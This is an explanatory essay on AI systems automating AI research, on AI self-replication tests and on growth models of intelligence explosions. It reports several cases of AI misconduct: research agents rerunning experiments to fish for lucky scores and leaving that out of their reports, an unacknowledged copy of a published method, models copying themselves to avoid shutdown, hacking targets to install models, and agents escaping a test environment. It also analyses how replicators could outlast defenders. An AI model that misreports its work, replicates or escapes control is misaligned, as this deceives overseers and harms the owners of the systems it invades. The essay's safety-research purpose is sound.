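Neural architecture search automates one job in AI research, choosing the layout of a neural network. In a well-known version from 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained one network, called the controller, to write descriptions of other networks. The system built each of these, trained it to recognise small images and tested it on images held back from training. The test score was the controller's reward, so its later proposals tended to be better than its early ones. The search went through 12,800 networks, using up to 800 graphics processors at once, and found one about as accurate as the best human designs. But it could use only the types of layer and connection that Zoph and Le had chosen in advance.

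AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, searches through computer programs, so nobody has to list the options. Somebody does have to supply a way to score them. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a paper about speeding up calculations on encrypted data, describes the procedure:

1. Set up: a person writes instructions, a first version of the program and an evaluator, which is code that scores other programs.
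2. Propose: the system picks earlier programs from its database, and a language model suggests changes to them.
3. Run: the system compiles each new program and passes it to the evaluator.
4. Score: the evaluator rates the programs, and the system ranks them.
5. Keep: the best programs that work correctly go into the database, and the system returns to the second step.

If the database held only the best program, the search could get stuck on minor variations of it. AlphaEvolve can avoid this by developing several separate populations of programs, or by keeping the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one.

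Google used AlphaEvolve on its own computing systems. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. AlphaEvolve also improved a kernel, a small program that performs one basic operation on a chip, that Google uses to train its Gemini family of language models. It found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which made the kernel 23% faster on average. AlphaEvolve also found logic that engineers could remove from a circuit for Google's AI chips.

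The faster kernel is a small-scale example of recursive improvement, because Gemini models propose AlphaEvolve's changes and the kernel helps train later Gemini models. According to Google, the kernel cut Gemini's total training time by only 1%, since it handles just part of the computation. A 100-day training run would finish one day earlier, and the same change cannot shorten later runs any further.

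Other developers soon built similar systems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) names three open-source ones, OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. Meta has KernelEvolve, which writes kernels for several kinds of AI chip. Some newer systems try to improve AI agents. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists AIDE2, which tests changes to the tools and instructions of an automated research program, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose coding agents modify their own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine selects agents by their scores on programming tests. Parts of its search procedure stay fixed, so it cannot rewrite everything that determines how well it improves.

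AlphaEvolve has also designed small AI systems. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers gave it a simple script for a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, for example to detect a dangerous request. They picked two of the best designs it found, one from early in the search and one from the end. The researchers still had to design the test environment, run a small search, investigate why the results were worse on held-out data, then run a larger search and fix computing bottlenecks. They recommend such systems for problems that people can express as optimising one or more numbers.

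### Writing code to a person's plan

Most programming has no automatic score, so a person has to explain what the code should do and judge whether it does. According to Anthropic's June 2026 report, *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at the company in May. That share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

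Anthropic acknowledges that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Such gains are also hard to value. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But the company presents this as work that would not have happened otherwise, so it did not save anyone four years. The report also puts Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks at 76%, up 50 percentage points in six months, with another instance of Claude judging whether each session had succeeded.

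Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tried to estimate what the eightfold increase means for research output. If each line of code is as good as before 2025 and no wordier, Kwa (2026) finds that standard economic models all imply that coding agents have more than doubled an Anthropic researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree. His assumption about quality is the weak point, because Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than theirs as recently as late 2025.

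In March, Anthropic also asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with its model Mythos Preview than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, which the company considers somewhat too high. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and how its questions were framed. METR also had experimental evidence that people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them.

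That evidence came from a randomised trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and the researchers randomly chose the ones for which they could use AI. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The outcome was the relative change in working time:

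S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The developers expected AI to reduce the time their tasks took by 24%, and afterwards believed it had reduced it by 20%. AI actually increased the time by 19%, so a task that would have taken two hours without it took about two hours and 23 minutes. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted reductions of nearly 40%. The researchers examined screen recordings and found evidence that five features of the setting contributed to the slowdown. They warned against applying the result to other kinds of programming or to later models.

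METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. In its February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced working time by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval for the change in time, −38% to +9%) and by 4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%). Both results are consistent with no effect.

The change from the first trial probably understates how much AI had improved. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their tasks without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took. METR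 concluded that AI had probably become more helpful since early 2025, but its data did not reliably show by how much.

One way to avoid the refusals is to give everyone AI and compare models. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot that METR published on November 30, randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot measures progress between two models on one easily scored task, not how much either model helps compared with working without AI.

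### Running whole experiments

An agent that can write code, run it and read the results can carry out experiments without a person at each step. Anthropic gives every new Claude model the same task of making the training code for a small AI model run as fast as possible without failing a set of checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic cautions that the size of these gains depends on how inefficient the original code is, and that they do not carry over to real training runs.

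The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People have already found many of the improvements, so further progress is harder. The AI company Prime Intellect had agents start from a version that needed 3,290 training steps, when the human record was 2,600. It cut off their internet access because agents in its earlier experiments had struggled to come up with new ideas, perhaps because they focused on other people's proposals. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did far better than the other models, but no agent invented a fundamentally new method, and the techniques that worked all resembled published ones.

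In other tests, agents try to improve an existing model. In PostTrainBench, an agent has a fixed amount of time to further train small language models to answer questions better. According to *AI R&D Automation*, the best agents, which used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, achieved improvements of 25–28%, compared with 51% for versions that people had tuned. Both models are now several releases old.

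OpenAI has used one model to help train another that it sells. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out post-training for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna after receiving a fairly vague instruction. Post-training teaches a model that has already learned from large amounts of text to be useful. OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks. It is the clearest case so far of one AI system training another for public release, but it is hard to evaluate. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page safety report on the models, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), does not mention Sol's role in training Luna. In the report, OpenAI rates all three GPT-5.6 models below its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

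Anthropic's most ambitious example is a study of whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The lowest expected score, the floor, is what the weak supervisor achieves by itself. The ceiling is what the strong model achieves after training on correct answers. The measure is the share of the gap that a method closes:

gap recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor is 60% and the ceiling is 80%, for example, a score of 70% recovers half the gap between them. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents recovered 97% after 800 hours of combined work, with computing that cost about $18,000. The agents proposed their own hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another.

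The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because two people working 40-hour weeks would have worked only a tenth as many hours as the agents. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Anthropic describes the project as open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues instead class it as a verifiable task (one whose result a computer can check), because people chose the problem and the agents could measure their progress against a score. Agents tend to improve first on such tasks, as *Rapid gains in some skills without gains in others* explains.

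### Choosing which ideas to pursue

Anthropic tried to measure research judgement directly. It collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had chosen a poor next step, showed Claude only what had happened before that choice, and asked what to do next. Another Claude, acting as judge, saw how the session ended and compared Claude's suggestion with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the researcher chose badly, so the results show improvement between models but not that Claude has better judgement than researchers. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

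Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether AI agents could carry out a complete research project (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training technique as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published method that lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, implement them and analyse the results.

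On a generous reading, Sol's method produced 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it slowed training, and at equal training time its share fell to 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's technique failed to improve performance. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until they got a better score by chance, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol left its reruns out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned its own only in passing. A research team would therefore have to check everything such an agent reported, which would use up some of the time the agent saved.

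Newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, scored higher but still below the original. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a partial, unacknowledged copy of SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the technique but gave up after several failed experiments. Implementing the idea was therefore an obstacle, as well as coming up with it.

The human standard in this test is demanding, because Epoch AI chose a paper that had succeeded, and many human projects produce nothing worth publishing. A fairer comparison would give several human teams the same problem and the same 3,000 hours. The result shows that these two models could not reliably repeat a recent success, but not how they compare with a typical researcher.

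Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions from two unpublished papers, rather than a score to beat. The papers' authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. One question was how far people can control the "personas" that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training examples. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, additional money for computing, and web access.

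The agents did almost all of the engineering on their own. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the ones the human researchers had started with.

The agents' next steps were much less impressive. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped promising hypotheses after small, inconclusive tests and finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent. They sent drafts to AI reviewers, which often made the same criticisms as the human experts, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of reconsidering the project. The researchers scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both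 clear rejections. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper on tabular data, called its main inference "a huge leap". A run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software failed in nearly all the same ways.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions and had their own solutions in mind. Blind review avoids that bias but has worse problems. Sakana's AI Scientist-v2 submitted three papers to a workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. But when two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and roughly half the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. Since generating papers costs little, a developer can also submit many and publicise the one that is accepted.

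The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues did not hide or misrepresent their results, unlike those in Epoch AI's test. They tended to drop attractive claims and report negative findings instead. The difference in tasks may explain this. An agent that has to beat a number can gain by repeating a run until it gets lucky, but doing so is less likely to satisfy a reviewer who reads the whole paper.

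A third test had similar results. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports on 25 research challenges in which agents had 12 hours and had to devise their own experiments and measures of success. All five models tested in November fell below the target.

How much these failures limit AI progress depends on how often progress requires this kind of research. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, are years apart, and that most gains come from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it. Genewein and colleagues give this view some support by attributing most improvements in training efficiency to many small changes. Kirgis and colleagues do not settle the question. Even if Anthropic is right, somebody has to decide which small changes to try at full scale, where a mistake can waste an expensive training run.

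### Two accounts from Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its heavy use of AI had not significantly sped up its progress. According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, an article in Decrypt, AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The laboratory's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Its model Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the laboratory attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

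Anthropic's figure of more than 80% is the share of lines that Claude writes, including those it writes under an engineer's direction, while Google DeepMind's 88% is the share of changes in which a person had some part. Both figures could therefore be true of the same company.

In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. He meant that AI helps to build its successors, though not necessarily alone. The News International covered the interview under the headline *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

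The October report was about whether progress had become faster, while Kavukcuoglu was explaining where it came from. Both can be right if improvements are getting harder to find, so that progress would have slowed without AI. A company can also release models more often without improving them faster if each one is a smaller improvement on the last. But if Kavukcuoglu's "recent gains" include Gemini 4 Argon, the two accounts disagree about the cause of its high score. Settling that would require estimating how good Argon would have been without AI's help.

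An outside assessment of Anthropic reached a different result. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It thought AI probably accounted for most of the increase, mainly by assisting people. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. The results may also differ because the two companies are progressing at different rates. *When better AI speeds up the building of AI* discusses what a faster pace at one company would imply for the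 next round.

### Narrow builders and narrow products

The forecast is about narrow systems that build other narrow systems. The table classifies each builder by the model that proposes the changes, and each product by what it can do once finished.

| Case | Builder | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Neural architecture search | Narrow: a network that only describes other networks | Narrow: an image classifier |
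| AlphaEvolve in Google's data centres and chips | General: a language model inside a search program | Narrow: scheduling rules, kernels and circuits, none of them AI systems |
| AlphaEvolve designing probes | General: a language model inside a search program | Narrow: a classifier |
| Claude writing code at Anthropic | General | Neither narrow nor separate: parts of the software used to develop later Claude models |
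| GPT-5.6 Sol training Luna | General | General: a smaller language model |
| NanoGPT speedrun and PostTrainBench | General | General but weak: small language models |
| Epoch AI's test | General | A method for training language models |
| Kirgis and colleagues, tabular data | General | Narrow: an attempted detector of unfamiliar data |

Neural architecture search is the only case in which a narrow system builds another narrow system. AlphaEvolve comes close if the whole system counts as the builder, because it can work only on problems whose solutions can be scored automatically. The language model inside it still gives it a very wide range, from data centres to pure mathematics.

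Google DeepMind's earlier system AlphaTensor was a narrow builder in the stricter sense, a specialised network that learned by trial and error to find faster ways of multiplying matrices. AlphaEvolve does the same job with a general language model, and being less narrow made it more useful in this case because it can also work on schedulers, circuits and probes.

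## Systems that copy themselves

An AI system needs much less invention to copy itself than to design a new system, because the system it is copying already exists. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what a machine would need to copy itself, and his scheme also applies to software.

### Von Neumann's machine

Von Neumann's design has four parts:

- A, a constructor, which can build any machine from a description of it
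- B, a copier, which duplicates any description without interpreting it
- C, a controller, which runs the other two in the right order
- φ(A + B + C), a description of the first three parts, stored on a tape

The controller has the constructor read the description and build a second constructor, copier and controller. It then has the copier duplicate the description, puts the duplicate into the new machine and starts it. The result is two complete machines:

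(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) → 2 × [(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)]

Von Neumann's machine uses its description twice, as instructions to follow and as data to copy. If the machine had to build the description by following instructions too, the description would have to contain a description of itself, and so on without end. Copying the description avoids this. Living cells also use their DNA in both ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it when they divide. Von Neumann described the scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

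The scheme also allows evolution, because an error in a machine's description passes to every later generation, while damage to its body does not. Von Neumann wanted to show that machines could grow more complex in this way, but his design was so fragile that almost any change would break it.

### The same parts in software

For a language model, the description is a set of files that contain the model's weights, the scaffolding that lets it run commands, and a prompt with its task. The copier is an ordinary file transfer. The constructor is the process that installs the software, loads the weights into memory and starts the model. The running model and its scaffolding act as the controller, a job done by a few lines of fixed code in a simple computer virus.

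Von Neumann's machine existed on an imaginary grid that supplied all its materials. A program needs chips with enough memory, electricity, a network connection, and access to a computer, with or without permission. Renting a server usually requires a means of payment and sometimes proof of identity, according to Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, which summarises a TechCrunch article. Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TechCrunch that unauthorised copying may be more likely in a place already set up to run powerful models. An AI company's own servers would provide the chips, power and software.

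### Growth until the computing power runs out

Suppose each copy of a system needs one chip, the number of copies doubles every hour, and 1,000 chips are available. Starting from one copy, the number after t hours is:

N(t) = min(2^t, 1,000)

There are 32 copies after five hours and 512 after nine. During the tenth hour, the copies run out of chips. A million chips would allow only about ten more hours of growth. Once the chips run out, the population can grow only as fast as it gains computing power, unless each copy starts using less.

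Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, built a simulator that leaves out this ceiling. According to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, the simulator produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours. If it started from a single copy, the number doubled about every 53 minutes. Palisade calls the figure an upper limit because the simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets as easy to hack as those in its experiments.

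If the work divides into separate parts, 1,000 copies of a system can do about 1,000 times as much of it as one. No copy is more skilled than the original, but more attempts can make success more likely. If each copy has a 1% chance of solving a problem, and the attempts are independent, at least one of 1,000 copies will almost certainly solve it. In practice, identical copies tend to make the same mistakes, and somebody has to recognise the right answer. If the model can't solve the problem at all, extra copies add expense without helping.

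Copying a model's files costs almost nothing, so most of the cost of self-replication comes from running the copies. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of renting hardware at $1–2 an hour for the smaller models Palisade tested and $5–8 for the largest. Running 1,000 copies of a smaller model for a day would therefore cost between $24,000 and $48,000. If the copies run on stolen computing power, the owner of the hardware pays instead and may notice the intrusion.

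AI systems that copy themselves onto cheap hardware run slowly. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic with poorly secured household devices. In one, the researchers split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. The model produced 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, so a 500-word page would take roughly half an hour.

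The researchers also considered Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) that had infected more than two million machines. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, a botnet of that size could run about 133,000 copies of the model, but its combined computing power would equal only about 40 of NVIDIA's H100 data-centre chips. The number of copies is therefore a poor guide to how much work they can do.

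### Early tests of replication

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI had crossed the "red line" of self-replication. They tested two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba. Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself* reports that, over ten trials, Meta's model made a working copy of itself 50% of the time and Alibaba's did so 90% of the time. In one scenario, the model had to detect an approaching shutdown and copy itself before it happened. In another, it had to copy itself and instruct the copy to do the same. When files were missing or programs conflicted, the models often closed other programs or restarted the computer.

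The researchers supplied the scaffolding and told the models to replicate. BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* treats that instruction as the main caveat. The copies went only to a separate filesystem, according to *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a critique that also found statistical gaps in the work. The models did not have to break into anyone else's computer, pay for one, or keep a copy running after its owner objected. Ten trials give only rough success rates. An observed rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate of about 24% to 76%, and 90% with about 60% to 98%.

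RepliBench (2025), a set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute, divides replication into obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, installing the model on new computers, and keeping it running there. Air and colleagues report that on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. According to Albeu, the models had trouble with identity checks and with keeping copies running for long periods.

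RepliBench tests each task separately, so a failure at one stage does not stop a model from attempting the next. This shows which skills a model lacks, but not how hard it is to use them all in sequence. If the stages were independent, a model that completed each of four stages 80% of the time would complete all four only 41% of the time.

The institute later reported that its measure of replication ability had risen from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. It saw no spontaneous attempts to replicate in its evaluations, but other researchers have set up conditions in which models do try. In one 2025 experiment that Air and colleagues cite, more than half of the models tried to replicate when they had access to a computing cluster and came under operational pressure. The success rates from these tests measure only whether a model can copy itself, not whether it will try.

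### The tests of 2026

Palisade's experiments combined breaking into a computer with copying a model onto it. The best open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, produced a working copy of itself in 33% of the runs in which it did not refuse the task. In one demonstration it copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy attacked the next machine, and nobody intervened after the first prompt.

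In 81% of its runs, Claude Opus 4.6 installed a copy of a Qwen model on a computer it had broken into, compared with 6% for Opus 4, released nine months earlier. It used Qwen because it could not access its own weights, but installing a model this way is most of the work of self-replication. Stronger models have appeared since.

Breaking in was sometimes easier than making a working copy. Opus 4.5 gained full control of the target in all 37 runs it did not refuse, but only six of them ended with a working copy. In von Neumann's terms, the model failed much more often at construction than at reaching the materials.

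The researchers gave the targets suitable graphics processors, put a deliberate weakness in each target, and told the agents where to find the targets. The targets also stored login details where an intruder could find them, which real web applications rarely do. The tests left out firewalls, monitoring and the search for a vulnerable machine with enough computing power. Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

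Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared the test environments to "soft jelly". He also pointed out that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every new copy would attract attention. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine where people work with AI, and that making a copy takes only 30 to 60 minutes. This answers the objection well for an AI company's network, but less well for an ordinary office, where such a transfer would stand out and suitable graphics processors are rare.

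Other researchers have tried to remove the dependence on a central server. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a prototype virus from the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and other institutions. It runs a language model on the graphics processors of the computers it infects and uses the model to work out how to infect more. The researchers supplied the scaffolding, so the prototype is better evidence of what people could build with existing models than of what a model would do alone.

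The Anthropic study tested whether replication could work on much weaker hardware. A 9-billion-parameter model got another model running on eight of nine types of device. In a second experiment, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 had to spread a smaller model through an isolated network of eight simulated Android devices. It reached all eight in four of five runs and seven in the fifth.

Here the researchers supplied devices that required no login. They described the result as an upper bound on real-world success, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). Critics also objected that the controlling model ran elsewhere, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). GLM-5.2 was spreading a different model, so it did not copy itself. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many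 of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

One of their results complicates the rule that copying does not improve skill. When earlier copies passed on notes about problems they had solved, the success rate for installing a model rose from 45% to as much as 84%, 华尔街见闻 reports. The model's weights stayed the same, but the notes became part of the description that later copies inherited. Von Neumann's scheme allows this kind of inherited change, though the gain here was limited to one task.

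Outside planned replication tests, AI systems have not yet made a lasting escape. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) uses this case to distinguish breaking in and breaking out, which have both happened, from full escape, which remains hypothetical. Engineers have so far contained such incidents by switching the models off, but that would not be enough if working copies survived on other people's computers.

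### Could a narrow system keep its copies alive?

Computer worms spread through networks with nobody directing them, which shows that copying takes almost no intelligence. A worm can rely on a short list of known weaknesses and fail on every machine without them, so it is narrow by any definition. An AI worm could also work out how to use unfamiliar devices. The 9-billion-parameter model in Anthropic's test did part of this, but because it was a language model, it was weak rather than narrow.

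Keeping a population of copies alive is harder, because owners and defenders remove them. Suppose the population would double in time T if nobody interfered, and defenders clear half the infected devices in time H. If both rates stay constant, the population grows when T is shorter than H and shrinks when T is longer.

When internet providers quarantined customers infected by Mirai, an earlier botnet, 92% of the infections disappeared within 14 days, compared with 74% when customers received no notification, according to La Nouvelle Tribune. At a constant rate, half the infections would have disappeared in about 3.8 days with quarantine and 7.2 days without notification. Zhou and Freeman expect an AI replicator on household devices to have a doubling time of days, so whether it spread or died out could depend on how quickly providers acted.

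Defenders can also fix the weaknesses that a worm exploits, and a worm with a fixed list of weaknesses can't spread further once they are all fixed. To survive, it would have to find new weaknesses, avoid detection and obtain more computing power, perhaps by earning money and passing identity checks. A system that could do all this would be hard to call narrow. Botnets survive without these abilities because their operators can supply new code and plans.

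However, a replicator can survive on devices that nobody looks after, so it does not have to defeat the best defenders. Kimwolf's two million infections suggest that there are many such devices. Specialised systems could also share the work. In Palisade's tests of open-weight models, one agent broke in and a second installed the copy, although both agents ran on the same general model.

Commenters on *Personality self replicators*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discuss whether crude replicators would appear before capable ones. One expects "r-selection", the biologists' term for producing many offspring and investing little in each. If so, the first lasting populations would probably be small models on neglected hardware, and defenders would gain some experience before facing anything more capable.

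## When better AI speeds up the building of AI

AI already does much of the work of building AI, but this does not necessarily speed up progress, because the remaining improvements get harder to find. Several researchers have used an equation from economics that weighs these two effects to estimate whether AI development could reach self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if human labour and computing power stay fixed. Their estimates from late 2026 fall near the threshold for this acceleration, and modest changes in the assumptions move them across it.

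### Jones's equation with AI as the researcher

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is the number of researchers, and δ sets how productive they are. In the AI version, A usually stands for efficiency, the amount of useful work a system does with a given amount of computing power.

The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for crowding. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 40%.

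The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. Dividing the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ · L^λ · A^(−β), which falls as A rises. If β is 0.5, the same number of researchers produces half the percentage growth once A has quadrupled. Jones suggested that technology still grew exponentially because the population grew.

AI could take the place of that growing population. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed amount of computing power, C. If their efficiency doubles, twice as many of them can run at once, so the research labour is L = C · A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

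dA/dt = δ · (C · A)^λ · A^(1−β) = k · A^r, with r = 1 + λ − β

The constant k combines δ and the computing power. Better AI supplies more labour, which adds λ to the exponent, but the remaining problems are harder, which subtracts β. Percentage growth speeds up only if r is greater than 1, which requires λ to exceed β.

If A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year, A equals e^t when r is exactly 1. Otherwise it is:

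A = (1 + (1 − r) · t)^(1/(1−r))

After four years, A is about 19 if r is 0.8, 55 if r is 1 and 3,125 if r is 1.2. All three start out growing at the same rate. By year four, that rate has fallen by almost half if r is 0.8 and risen fivefold if r is 1.2. If r is 1.2, A becomes infinite at year five.

Ord (2026) sets out this derivation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* and doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. He treats the date as a sign that some factor the equation leaves out must dominate growth before then. Growth could still follow the equation closely while A rose by many orders of magnitude.

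The equation applies to AI that can do every part of AI research as well as people can. Such a system could be useless at everything else, so the equation does not require general intelligence. Today's agents do not meet this condition because they are still poor at deciding which ideas to pursue. While people do part of the work, doubling AI's efficiency does not double the research labour, and the simple formula for r does not hold.

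A also measures only efficiency, so an r above 1 describes an explosion in the quantity of research labour. Ord considers this something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent whenever that helped more.

### Improvements that arrive in rounds

Jones's equation treats progress as continuous, so each tiny gain immediately speeds up the next. In practice, somebody has to design, train and test a new system before it can contribute to research. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and argues that it largely determines whether growth can head towards infinity.

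Suppose the generation time is fixed at T years. Each round then adds a lump to A, based on its level at the start of the round:

A(next) = A + T · k · A^r

With half-year rounds and the same starting values as before, the results are much lower:

| r | Continuous, year 4 | Continuous, year 5 | Half-year rounds, year 4 | Half-year rounds, year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19 | 32 | 14 | 23 |
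| 1.0 | 55 | 148 | 26 | 58 |
| 1.2 | 3,125 | Infinite | 72 | 370 |

A no longer becomes infinite, because only ten rounds fit into five years and each adds a finite amount. Growth in the last row is still faster than exponential. Exponential growth would multiply A by the same factor in every round, but here the first round multiplies it by 1.5 and the tenth by about 2.4. Shorter rounds bring A closer to the continuous result. With quarter-year rounds, A reaches about 200 by year four.

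Ord proves a theorem that covers rounds of any length. A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if both of these conditions hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total, so infinitely many rounds fit into a limited period.
2. The improvements add up to an infinite total.

If the first round takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all the rounds together take two years. A then becomes infinite by the end of those two years, even if each round adds only a single unit to it. If the rounds instead take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they also shrink towards zero, but their total length has no limit. A then cannot become infinite in a finite time, even if each round multiplies it by an ever larger number.

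In 1985, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described how AI could speed up the research that makes computers faster. Computing speeds were doubling about every two years. If AI programs took over this research, each doubling would also double the speed of the researchers. The first doubling would take two years, the next one year, then half a year, and computing speed would reach infinity after four years. Solomonoff's example leaves out the growing difficulty of making chips faster and the time it takes to build a new factory.

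Generation times vary widely. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades, and improving a model's main training run takes months. Rewriting the instructions and control software around a model can take seconds, but such changes affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research. Ord expects them to stop yielding improvements if the model itself stays the same.

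Training is harder to shorten. Eth and Davidson (2025) propose in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* using part of each efficiency gain to make the next training run shorter. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before it, any number of runs fit into 20 months. If each takes 75% as long, they fit into eight months. Shortening runs this way meets Ord's first condition, but it leaves less of the gain for making the systems more capable. Ord also thinks training times would reach a minimum.

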